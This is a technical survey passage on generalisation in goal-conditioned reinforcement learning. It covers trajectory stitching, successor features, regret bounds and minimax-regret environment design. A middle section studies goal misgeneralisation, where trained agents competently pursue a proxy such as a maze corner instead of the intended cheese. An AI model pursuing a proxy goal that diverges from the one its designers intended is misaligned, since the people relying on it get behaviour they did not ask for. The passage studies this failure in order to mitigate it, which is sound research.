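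With neural networks, success fell as distance grew. Myers and colleagues describe this with η, the share of its success rate that a policy keeps when the distance doubles. CMD-1, which uses a quasimetric network, had an η of about 0.8. Methods that used the ordinary straight-line distance between learned representations had an η of about 0.5. If η stayed constant over six doublings, CMD-1 would keep 26% of its short-range success and the others 1.6%. A random policy was perfectly planning invariant, since it ignored the goal, but it generalised poorly because it lacked the short-range skill.

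In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot trained on goals at most 10 metres away and was tested on more distant ones. Both the learning algorithm and the type of network affected its performance, and no method generalised perfectly. The quasimetric network also had a higher η than a standard one in a winding maze and on a simulated humanoid.

A quasimetric network does not always help. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) found that it lowered success and slowed learning on a task of moving boxes around a grid. They think this is because the shortest path between two arrangements has the same length in both directions, so a network that allows for different lengths is needlessly complicated.

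### Errors over many legs

Suppose a trip along the corridor has 50 legs of 8 metres each. The robot succeeds on each leg with probability 99%, independently of the others, and one failure ends the trip. It then completes 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its trips. To complete 95% of them, it would need a success rate of 99.9% per leg.

Myers and colleagues are more optimistic about long distances. They define a policy's reach as the sum of its success rates over all distances, in units of the short range. If η is constant, the reach is infinite when η is at least 1/2. For smaller η, the reach is 1 + η/(1 − 2η), which is only 1.125 when η = 0.1. But η is not constant when legs fail independently. The robot above keeps 99% of its success rate when a trip goes from one leg to two, but only 72% from 32 to 64 and 28% from 128 to 256. Its reach is about 100 legs.

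If the failures are not independent, we can only guarantee that the chance of failing on at least one leg is no more than the sum of the chances for each leg, which is 50% here. But a robot that can retry a failed leg may do much better. With one independent retry per leg, it would complete 99.5% of its trips.

These figures require 99% success on each leg of the route, and a 99% average over all short trips does not guarantee that. Suppose one of 100 possible legs always fails and the rest always succeed. The average is still 99%, but a trip over 50 of them chosen at random has a 50% chance of including the one that fails.

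### Joining pieces of different recordings

An agent that learns from recordings may have to join pieces of different recordings, which is called trajectory stitching. Suppose some recordings show trips from the dock through the lobby to the canteen, and others show trips from the kitchen through the lobby to the archive. No single recording shows the whole trip from the dock to the archive, so to learn it the agent has to join the dock-to-lobby part of one recording to the lobby-to-archive part of another.

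*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty in terms of pairs of situations and goals. Goal-conditioned imitation usually relies on hindsight relabelling, which pairs a situation only with goals that the same recording reached later. The dock and the archive each appear in the training data, but never as a pair, so this pair has an infinite density ratio. The paper argues that we should not expect imitation to stitch, even with unlimited data and very large networks. Goal-conditioned imitation methods failed on the datasets built to test this, and the paper suggests adding artificial goals to the data as a remedy.

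*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction to define two distributions of tasks. Both start from a recorded situation. In an ordinary task, the goal is a place that one of the recorded drivers went on to visit. In the other distribution, the goal is a place that a mixture of the drivers would visit. At each step, the mixture acts like a driver picked at random from those who passed through its current situation. From the dock, the ordinary goals are the lobby and the canteen. The mixture can also reach the archive, by switching from one driver to another in the lobby.

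Their method, TD-Aug, trains a generative model to produce places that the mixture could reach after a given situation and action. The model learns partly from what happened later in the same recording and, for times further ahead, from its own predictions at a later point in that recording. This is a form of temporal-difference learning, which improves a prediction by comparing it with a later one. It means that a recording that passes through the lobby can pick up destinations from other recordings that also pass through it. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, with half the goals from the recordings and half from the model.

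Lawson and colleagues tested this in mazes where each recording covered at most four cells, but the test tasks could span the whole maze. The table gives the success rates of four methods. The second method also uses imagined goals, but its model learns only from later events in the same recording. The fourth, QRL, is an older method that learns a quasimetric.

| Maze | Imitation | Imagined goals without joining | TD-Aug | QRL |
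|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 55% | 70% | 99% | 88% |
| Large | 26% | 28% | 97% | 89% |
| Giant | 0% | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| With random teleporters | 44% | 48% | 66% | 2% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 79% | 58% |

Extra artificial goals alone did little (second column), so most of the improvement seems to come from joining recordings. QRL matched TD-Aug in the giant maze but almost always failed in the maze with random teleporters. This fits the theory, whose simplest version requires a deterministic environment.

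In mazes where the agent saw only images, TD-Aug raised the average success rate from 29% to 56%, although another method, HIQL, reached 69%. In tasks with a robot arm, each recording showed a single action, such as moving one cube or pressing one button, while the tests required several. TD-Aug raised the average on these tasks from 13% to 52%, compared with 44% for imitation of longer recordings that contained several actions.

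Joining recordings cannot supply a missing step. If no recording leaves the lobby toward the archive, the mixture never gets there either. The method also may not find the best route. Lawson and colleagues prove that with a perfect model and only imagined goals, TD-Aug is equivalent to one round of improvement on the mixture's behaviour.

### Successor features

Some goals have parts that apply at the same time, such as a room to reach and a room to avoid. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for each step as a weighted sum of features:

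r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w.

The vector φ describes what happens in the step, and the weight vector w gives the value of each feature under the current goal. The successor features ψ^π(s, a) are the expected discounted sums of the features if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows policy π. The expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations, so the policy's expected discounted reward is

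Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w.

An agent that knows ψ^π can therefore evaluate π for any new w without further attempts.

Suppose one feature is 1 when the robot first enters Room A and the other is 1 when it first enters Room B. The short route to B passes through A, but a detour avoids it. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the successor features are about (0.9, 0) for going to A and stopping there, (0.9, 0.8) for the short route to B, and (0, 0.7) for the detour. The table gives the value of each behaviour under four goals.

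| Goal | Weights on A and B | Go to A | Short route to B | Detour to B | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach A | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Avoid A | (−1, 0) | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach B and avoid A | (−1, 1) | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |

In every column, the last value is the sum of the two above it, because the value of a fixed behaviour is linear in the reward. But the best achievable value is not linear. It is 0.8 for "reach B" and 0 for "avoid A", but 0.7 for the two together, because the robot has to change its route. Similarly, "reach A" and "avoid A" have opposite weights, so every behaviour's value under one is the negative of its value under the other, yet their best values are 0.9 and 0.

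The best behaviour can also change abruptly. If entering A carries a penalty of x, the short route to B is worth 0.8 − 0.9x and the detour is still worth 0.7. The robot should switch to the detour as soon as x exceeds 1/9.

### Generalised policy improvement

Suppose the agent has already learned several policies π₁, …, πₙ. Generalised policy improvement evaluates each available action followed by each of these policies and takes the action with the highest value:

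π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a).

Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every old policy in every situation. Choosing one action this way and then following the corresponding old policy cannot be worse than following any old policy from the start. The same holds at each later step, so choosing every action this way cannot be worse. If the estimated values are off by at most ε, the new policy can fall short of the best old policy by at most 2ε/(1−γ).

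Suppose the robot has learned policies for "reach A" and "reach B", and someone now asks it to reach B and avoid A. The short route and the detour start at separate doors, which lock behind the robot. Both old policies would take the robot through A. But going through the detour's door and then following the "reach B" policy is worth 0.7 on the new goal, so generalised policy improvement picks the detour.

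This works only if the robot can predict what happens after it enters the detour, where neither policy normally goes, so the training data must include that door. The method also needs an old policy that does something useful for the new goal. If the new goal is Room C, in a wing that neither policy enters, the successor feature for C is zero for both policies from almost everywhere, and the robot has no basis for choosing one action over another until it is next to C.

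### Distance from the nearest trained goal

Barreto and colleagues also bound the regret on a new goal. Let w₁, …, wₙ be the weight vectors for which the agent has learned optimal policies, and let φ_max be the largest possible length of the feature vector. For a new goal w,

regret ≤ [2/(1−γ)] · (φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε).

When ε is zero, the proof follows the same steps as the one for the covering radius. For the same behaviour, the rewards under w and wⱼ differ by at most φ_max · ‖w − wⱼ‖ per step, so the returns differ by at most 1/(1−γ) times that. The factor of 2 arises because the return of w's best policy can fall by this much when the goal changes from w to wⱼ, and the return of the agent's policy for wⱼ can fall by this much when the goal changes back. Generalised policy improvement does at least as well on w as the policy for wⱼ, so the bound also holds for it. This gives a Lipschitz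 bound in which the distance between goals is the distance between their weight vectors.

The bound can be very loose. The weights for "reach B and avoid A" are at distance 1 from those for "reach B", so with γ = 0.95 and φ_max = 1 the bound is 40, although the robot in the example has no regret. Guaranteeing regret of at most 0.1 would require a trained weight vector within 0.0025 of the new goal's. If each room has its own feature, the weight vectors for any two rooms are √2 apart, so training on more rooms never improves the bound for an untrained room.

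In practice, the method can do better than this. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach 4 of 12 target positions. Although each target's weight vector was at distance √2 from the others, performance on the eight untrained targets also rose during training. The features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so they already described the rewards for the untrained ones.

In another experiment, an agent had to collect or avoid three types of object while crossing four rooms. The rewards for the three types changed at random over 250 tasks. The agent's average return was more than twice that of a method that reused old policies in a simpler way.

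A reward that is not exactly a weighted sum of the features adds another source of error. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that guarantees are still possible for such tasks. Di Ventura and colleagues give a bound with three terms: the distance to the nearest trained weight vector, the part of the reward that the features cannot express, and the error in the learned successor features. Universal successor features, which learn a policy for every weight vector with one network, remove the first term but may increase the third where training covers few weight vectors. In a small grid world where Di Ventura and colleagues could calculate all the errors exactly, different methods had similar total errors from different sources.

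### Connected support

Successor features require someone to supply or learn a suitable list of features. *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that has to discover the parts itself. A teacher network generates the tasks. For each task, the teacher's first-layer weights are a weighted sum of only a few of the available modules. The learner sees each task's inputs and outputs but not the modules. Schug and colleagues set two conditions on the training tasks.

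- Compositional support means that every module occurs in at least one training task.
- Connected support means that a chain of training tasks links any two of them, with each task sharing a module with the next.

For example, suppose there are six modules and training uses the pairs 1+2, 2+3, 4+5 and 5+6. Every module occurs in training, but the learner can still fail on the new pair 1+6. No training task links modules 1–3 with modules 4–6, so the learner may number the network's internal units differently in the two groups. If it does, adding module 1 to module 6 combines weights that belong to different units. Training on the pair 3+4 as well forces the learner to use the same numbering throughout.

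Under these conditions, a learner that fits the training tasks perfectly can solve every combination of the modules. The number of training tasks it needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules. For instance, 100 modules form 4,950 pairs, but 99 suitably chosen pairs are enough to connect them, with three random tasks for each. Schug and colleagues give counterexamples showing that the guarantee can fail if either condition is missing.

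The theorem makes other strong assumptions. The learner has unlimited data for each training task, and its network is exactly the right size, because a network with spare modules could store each task separately. The learner also sees examples of the new task, from which it works out how much of each module to use. A robot that receives only an instruction would have to infer this from the wording. In experiments with limited data, Schug and colleagues found that modular networks could generalise to new combinations of preferences and goals, while non-modular ones could not.

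An older approach divides the description of the goal into parts. *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL* (Islam, Zang and colleagues, 2022) converts an image of the goal into several codes from a learned dictionary. On coloured digits, one code mostly represented the shape and the other the colour. With ten shapes and ten colours, 20 codes could describe 100 goals. In a maze, agents trained on 8 or 16 goals reached four new ones in fewer steps with these codes than without them. Islam and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the return for unseen goals, but it assumes that these goals come from the same distribution as the training goals. It therefore covers the error from training on a limited sample of goals, but not the error from a change in their distribution.

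More recent work shows that reusable parts are hard to learn. In *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026), one network generates the weights of another to solve one-dimensional puzzles. Telling the system which task it was solving helped on familiar tasks but hurt on new ones. The system was less clearly able to produce exact solutions for new combinations of familiar transformations than for single transformations it had never seen. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives conditions under which a language model's training data determine its separate skills and the rules for passing information between them. These conditions do not establish that the model can combine the parts correctly.

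### Parts that interact

Training can cover every part of a goal and still give no evidence of how the parts interact. Suppose the robot has practised driving on flat floors with and without a load, and up a ramp without one, and has always succeeded. If it tries to carry a load up the ramp, its wheels slip and it never arrives. A longer route without a ramp was available, so its regret is 1. Its training covered both floor types and both load conditions, and linked them through unloaded runs on flat floors, but never included a loaded run up the ramp, where the wheels slip.

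This does not contradict the theorem about connected support, which assumes that modules always combine by adding their weights. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) makes a similar assumption. It considers functions of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)],

where χ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are each functions of one variable. Networks that processed the two inputs separately before combining them generalised far beyond their training data. The robot's problem could fit this form too, if its wheels slip when the load plus the slope exceeds some threshold. But all the training runs were below the threshold, so they cannot show where it lies. Separate representations of the parts are therefore not always enough, and Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, describe the conditions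 under which they are enough as still unclear.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues found a similar failure in a box-moving task. They divided a six-by-six grid into quarters and trained agents to move all the boxes from one quarter to an adjacent one. In the test, the boxes had to go to the diagonally opposite quarter, which the agents could do with two familiar moves in a row. The starting and final arrangements had both occurred in training, but not as a pair.

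Agents that used temporal-difference learning succeeded almost every time with one box but never with four. They should have moved all four boxes to an adjacent quarter before moving any of them on, but they sometimes moved one box ahead of the others, which created an arrangement they had never seen.

Agents did much better in a second test, where every arrangement they could create had occurred in training. They trained on a five-by-five grid with one of three boxes already in place, then had to move all three in the test. Most methods did nearly as well as in training, including some that learned only from the outcomes of whole runs and had no explicit way to join pieces. Using larger networks narrowed the remaining gap more than switching between these methods and ones that explicitly join pieces.

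Training on more arrangements could make the first test as easy as the second in this respect, but the number of arrangements grows quickly. Three boxes on a four-by-four grid can be arranged in 560 ways, while eight boxes on a five-by-five grid can be arranged in more than a million.

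## Rare cases that separate the intended goal from a proxy

An agent that meets an unfamiliar case may get stuck, as the agents with four boxes did. It may also competently pursue the wrong goal even though the grading was correct, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

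Suppose a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, because it earns almost as much reward in training as finding the cheese. The mouse may learn either goal, and the difference shows only when the cheese is somewhere else.

### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turn this example into a formal model in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as a wall layout with positions for the mouse and the cheese. The policy sees the whole level, so the position of the cheese works like a stated goal. The walls also differ between levels, so the environment varies as well as the goal. The earlier averages still apply, with levels in place of goals.

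The model compares an intended goal with a proxy goal.

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy has a regret of more than C on the intended goal.

If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere and within reach, the mouse can go to the corner, stay there and never eat. If the cheese is walled off, the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy gets no reward.

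A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing. The rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### When low training regret permits the proxy

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy with an average regret of at most ε. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, some policy meets this training standard, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and has a deployment regret of more than βC.

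The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy on every level and has regret of more than C on each distinguishing level. This policy has no regret on non-distinguishing levels. Its regret on distinguishing levels is at most 1, and they make up a share α of training, so its training regret is at most α and therefore at most ε. Distinguishing levels make up a share β of deployment, so its regret there is more than βC.

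If 1% of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, a mouse that always runs to the corner can succeed on 99% of training runs and fail on every run in deployment. The arithmetic is the same as for the cellar rooms. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds it depends on the learning algorithm.

The density ratio gives a partial converse. Suppose training and deployment draw levels in the same way within each class. Every distinguishing level then has a ratio of β/α and every other level a ratio of (1−β)/(1−α), which is smaller, so

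deployment regret ≤ (β/α) · ε.

The right-hand side is at most βC when α is at least ε/C. With ε = 1% and C = 0.5, the failure in Theorem 1 is possible if the share is 1% or less and impossible if it is 2% or more. Between 1% and 2%, whether it is possible depends on how much worse the proxy does on each level.

The converse fails if the two distributions differ within a class. Suppose the cheese is one step from the corner in every distinguishing training maze, but can be anywhere in deployment. Even with α at 10%, the density ratio is infinite for mazes where the cheese is farther from the corner. Training would give a mouse that runs to the corner and looks around no reason to change.

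### Minimax regret

Ordinary training reduces the average regret over a fixed distribution. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose worst regret on any level is smallest:

min over π of max over levels θ of Reg(π, θ).

Researchers approximate this with unsupervised environment design, in which a second program, the adversary, selects levels where the agent's regret is high. As the agent trains on those levels, its regret there falls, and the adversary selects others. If the mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is highest in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary keeps selecting those mazes until the mouse learns to follow the cheese.

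By Theorem 2, a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the smallest achievable has regret at most ε under every deployment distribution on the adversary's levels. This follows because average regret over levels cannot exceed the worst regret, and the smallest achievable worst regret is zero, since a policy that sees the level can act optimally on each one. The proof does not use the shares α and β. Conversely, a policy with regret at most ε under every distribution has worst regret at most ε. If the adversary only comes within δ of the highest regret, the bound weakens to ε + δ.

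The proof is short because the theorem has a strong premise. Its guarantee depends on the worst regret, as in the covering-radius bound, whereas ε in Theorem 1 limits only the average regret. A small worst regret is sufficient for safety against the proxy, but the theorem doesn't show whether training can achieve it.

The adversary needs to use regret rather than raw return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that selected the levels with the lowest return. In most settings, about 80% of the levels it kept had unreachable cheese, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner. Agents trained this way did badly even on ordinary levels. Regret is zero in an unsolvable maze, so an adversary that measures regret accurately gains nothing by choosing one.

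### Experiments in grid worlds

They tested the theory in three environments, each a 13-by-13 grid with random walls.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Levels that separate the goals | Share that random training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese placed anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
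| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

The share α ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The tests used only the kinds of level in the fourth column, so β was close to 1. The experiments compared three training methods.

- Domain randomisation draws new levels from the fixed training distribution.
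- Prioritised level replay draws levels from the same distribution, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains only on those.
- ACCEL does the same but also edits stored levels, for example by moving a wall, and keeps the edited copies that have high regret. In the main experiments, its edits could copy the arrangement that made a level distinguishing but could not create it.

The last column of the table gives the results for domain randomisation. Below those shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, they headed for the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys, so they had not simply become incompetent.

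The adversarial methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. With cheese in the corner, all of them worked when the share of distinguishing levels was 1%. ACCEL with exact regrets worked in every environment at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, 1 in 100,000, a run of domain randomisation in the cheese environments would draw only about 16 distinguishing mazes out of about 1.6 million. ACCEL could find such mazes and fill its store with variants of them. Maps of success by cheese position still showed positions where some methods' policies did poorly, so these policies had not reached the ideal in Theorem 2.

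Longer training is an alternative because it reduces ε. In the dish environment, agents trained with domain randomisation at a share of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralising when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, however, domain randomisation still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most adversarial methods did after 200 million.

### Generating and grading the rare levels

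Theorem 2 covers only levels that the adversary can produce. When α was 0, replay and the main version of ACCEL failed because neither could put the cheese outside the corner. A version of ACCEL whose edits moved the cheese at random succeeded even then. The designer therefore doesn't have to know the proxy, but the generator has to vary whatever separates the proxy from the intended goal. Moving the cheese is an easy idea to think of in a maze, but a designer who never thought of location as a possible proxy might keep the cheese in one place.

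A narrower range of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy may sometimes be enough. In one test, the cheese appeared only in a square region around the corner during training, but could appear anywhere in deployment. The adversarial methods avoided misgeneralisation in some of these cases, while domain randomisation did badly for every size of region.

The reward also has to be right on the rare levels. If a faulty sensor recorded that the mouse had found the cheese whenever it reached the corner, moving the cheese would produce no measured regret, and the adversary would not be rewarded for selecting that maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward on distinguishing levels and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

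### Estimating regret

The adversary also has to identify a distinguishing level when it draws one. In the grid worlds, a search algorithm could calculate a level's best achievable return exactly. This is rarely possible elsewhere, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested estimating it as the highest return the agent had ever obtained on that level.

That estimate failed in the environment with keys and chests. When there are only three chests, an agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so the estimate of the best return was too low on the levels that mattered. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. ACCEL's greater freedom to edit levels seems to have helped it fill its store with the wrong ones.

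*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) uses random mazes that contain a key and a locked door, but the agent can usually walk around the door. Only a few mazes require the key, and these are the hardest to learn. One common estimate of regret gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than expected, which is nearly the opposite of what the designer wants. Another requires the agent to make at least one good attempt, which is unlikely on the hardest levels.

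Their own estimate uses the agent's running prediction of its total reward for the attempt. If the prediction starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.8, the agent has found a position from which it does better than its average from the start. In a deterministic environment with accurate predictions, the best policy can earn at least 0.8, so the regret is at least 0.3. Real predictions contain errors, so the estimate also compares the best point with later ones and averages the results over the attempt. They also train a generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it, so that the generator gets feedback on each part instead of one score for the whole maze. The new estimate improved every method they tried it with, and the generator's advantage grew with the size of the maze.

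Predictions can be too high in unsolvable mazes, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved. Learnability, another popular score, has the same effect. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes it as p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. It is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability to choose levels, since exact regret is intractable in complex environments.

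These scores could miss goal misgeneralisation. A mouse that always goes to the corner and waits there has a success rate of 0% when the cheese is off its path. Regret is then close to 1, but learnability is zero, the same as for a maze with the cheese walled off. Random exploration may occasionally take the mouse to the cheese and give the level a positive score, but this becomes less likely as the mouse's habit gets stronger. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

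### Levels whose regret cannot be reduced

Theorem 2 also requires that one policy can do well on every level. This condition fails when levels look the same to the agent but require different actions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes with the goal at opposite ends of the crossbar. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end. The agent cannot see which maze it is in, so the best it can do is guess, for an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1.

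Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, which pay at most 0.9, so their regret can't exceed 0.9. The adversary always picks the T-mazes, where regret is higher but the agent has nothing left to learn. An agent that guesses in T-mazes and stands still in ordinary ones already minimises the worst-case regret. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to such cases by adding a term to the guarantee. The term is the smallest achievable worst regret minus the smallest achievable average regret in deployment. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes, the term is 1 − 0 = 1. The guarantee is then uninformative, because it allows a loss greater than 0.9, the maximum reward in those mazes.

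The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose, called ReMiDi, repeats the game in stages.

1. Train the agent against the adversary until the worst regret stops falling.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose.
3. Remove those levels and repeat with the rest, changing the agent's behaviour only in new situations.

Each stage preserves the earlier guarantee and either lowers the worst regret on the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged. In one test, the agent had to pull the right lever out of 64. Some levels showed which lever was right, and others hid it but had rewards and penalties ten times as large. Guessing on a hidden level gives a regret of about 19.7, while the worst possible regret on a visible level is 2. Ordinary minimax training therefore used hidden levels almost exclusively, and its agent failed even when it could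 see the answer. ReMiDi's agent was right every time on visible levels and guessed as well as the minimax agent on hidden ones.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce the problem and note that it had rarely mattered in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy could often do well on all of the levels. Another is that rough estimates of regret don't reliably identify the irreducible cases, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also needs to know which observations could have come from the removed levels, which is hard to calculate outside small test problems. All of these guarantees require the game between agent and adversary to converge, and convergence isn't guaranteed.

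### Preferences that training leaves open

If the training levels never separate two goals, the reward cannot determine which one the agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. The outcome must then depend on something else, such as how prominent each goal is in the agent's input. In the dish experiments, six input channels marked the position of the dish and only one marked the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish a single channel too, even domain randomisation became fairly robust when only a small share of levels distinguished the goals.

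Brown and Young (2026) examine such preferences systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. If the maze contains no other object, an agent earns the same reward whether it pursues red things, crosses or objects in general.

Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each. They then trained copies of each agent on one of eight goals in a second stage, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. Further agents, trained with a distractor (an object that earned no reward), brought the total to 298. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had never been goals. Each pair appeared in 100 mazes, and they recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

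The agents' choices were mostly coherent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score to every object so that the difference between two objects' scores predicted how often the agent would choose one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent that preferred a red ring to a blue cross, and a blue cross to a black diamond, would therefore usually prefer the red ring to the black diamond. Training had not required this coherence. Coherent preferences aren't necessarily the intended ones, because an agent that consistently prefers the proxy is just as coherent.

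Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did, and the cross had the most influence of any feature. An agent trained on a red cross pursued crosses more than red things, but one trained on a red diamond pursued red things more than diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

Agents also kept some preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross cared more about red, and much less about crosses, than one trained only on the red cross. Reversing the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably if the goals shared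 a feature, but had little effect otherwise.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young use a simple model, called latent policy gradients, to predict these preferences from an agent's training history. The vector φ lists an object's colour and shape, and the value of the object is

v = φ · S w.

The ten numbers in w change during simulated training. The matrix S is the same for all agents and determines how quickly they learn to value each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another.

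1. Every entry of w starts at the same value.
2. For each training stage, gradient ascent adjusts w to make the goal more likely to be chosen over nothing. This probability is e^v/(1 + e^v). A bonus for randomness, with weight τ, keeps v from growing without limit.
3. For a test pair, the predicted chances of reaching each object are proportional to e^v for that object, and the chance of reaching neither is proportional to 1.

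If a stage runs to convergence without a distractor, it changes w in a single direction until the goal's value is 1/τ. Other objects gain or lose value according to their similarity to the goal, as measured by the matrix SSᵀ. The table shows the resulting value of each feature as a fraction of 1/τ, using the fitted matrix and starting from w = 0.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
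| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

These numbers reproduce the pattern in the agents. After training on the red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 0.56 − 0.14 = 0.42, so the second stage has to add only 0.58. Part of that increase goes to red, leaving less for the cross. The value of the diamond hardly changes, because nothing in the second stage penalises it.

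The model has 57 fitted parameters, shared across all 298 agents. Its average KL divergence from the observed choices was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a uniform guess and 0.092 for scores fitted to each agent separately. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut cases. The figure was 79.03% when Brown and Young left out attempts that reached neither object and rescaled the rest.

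The model also worked on training histories it was not fitted to. Holding out a quarter of the histories barely changed the divergence (0.153). A model fitted only to one-stage agents had a divergence of 0.185 on two-stage agents, about half that of a uniform guess. A model that used only the last stage of training predicted much worse (0.204). But one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model (0.153), so order explains little of the overall variation.

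To fit the model, Brown and Young needed to know how other agents had behaved on the same kinds of test pair. A designer with a single agent and no such tests could not estimate S. The experiments also used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one random seed per training history. Image-processing networks of this type are known to be strongly influenced by shape, so agents with a different architecture may favour other features.

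## Uniform training goals and the worst-case argument

For a designer who knows nothing about future requests, the obvious choice is to train on every goal equally often. This minimizes the largest possible density ratio, which is 1/p(g) for the rarest training goal g. If the goals are 100 rooms, at least one room gets 1% of training or less, so this ratio is at least 100, and only uniform training achieves 100. Spending 90% of training on one room and splitting the rest equally among the other 99 raises the ratio to 990.

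Uniform training is therefore a minimax choice, because it gives the best guarantee against the worst target. Unlike minimax regret training, it fixes the goals in advance and doesn't adjust them to the agent's performance. But the argument treats the training regret as fixed, although changing p also changes what the robot learns. More detailed arguments for uniform goals depend on what the agent has to do with a goal after training.

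### Searching for a hidden goal

*Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that must learn new tasks quickly in a familiar environment. In the simplest case, a robot must find the room that contains a reward without being told which one it is. Each attempt ends in one room, and once the robot has found the reward, it returns to that room on every later attempt.

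For this problem only, let p(g) be the probability that the reward is in room g, and let ρ(g) be the probability that an attempt ends there. The robot needs 1/ρ(g) attempts on average to find a reward in room g, so its expected cost is

Σ p(g) / ρ(g).

If the designer knows p, the best searcher makes ρ(g) proportional to √p(g). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a short proof:

(Σ √p)² = (Σ √(p/ρ) · √ρ)² ≤ (Σ p/ρ) · (Σ ρ) = Σ p/ρ.

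The cost can therefore never fall below (Σ √p)², and it reaches this value exactly when ρ is proportional to √p.

Suppose the reward is in one particular room with probability 90%, and the other 99 rooms share the remaining 10% equally.

| Searcher | Attempts spent on the likely room | Average cost if the reward is there | Average cost if it is elsewhere | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule | 23% | 4.3 | 129 | 16.8 |
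| Uniform | 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Matches p | 90% | 1.1 | 990 | 100 |

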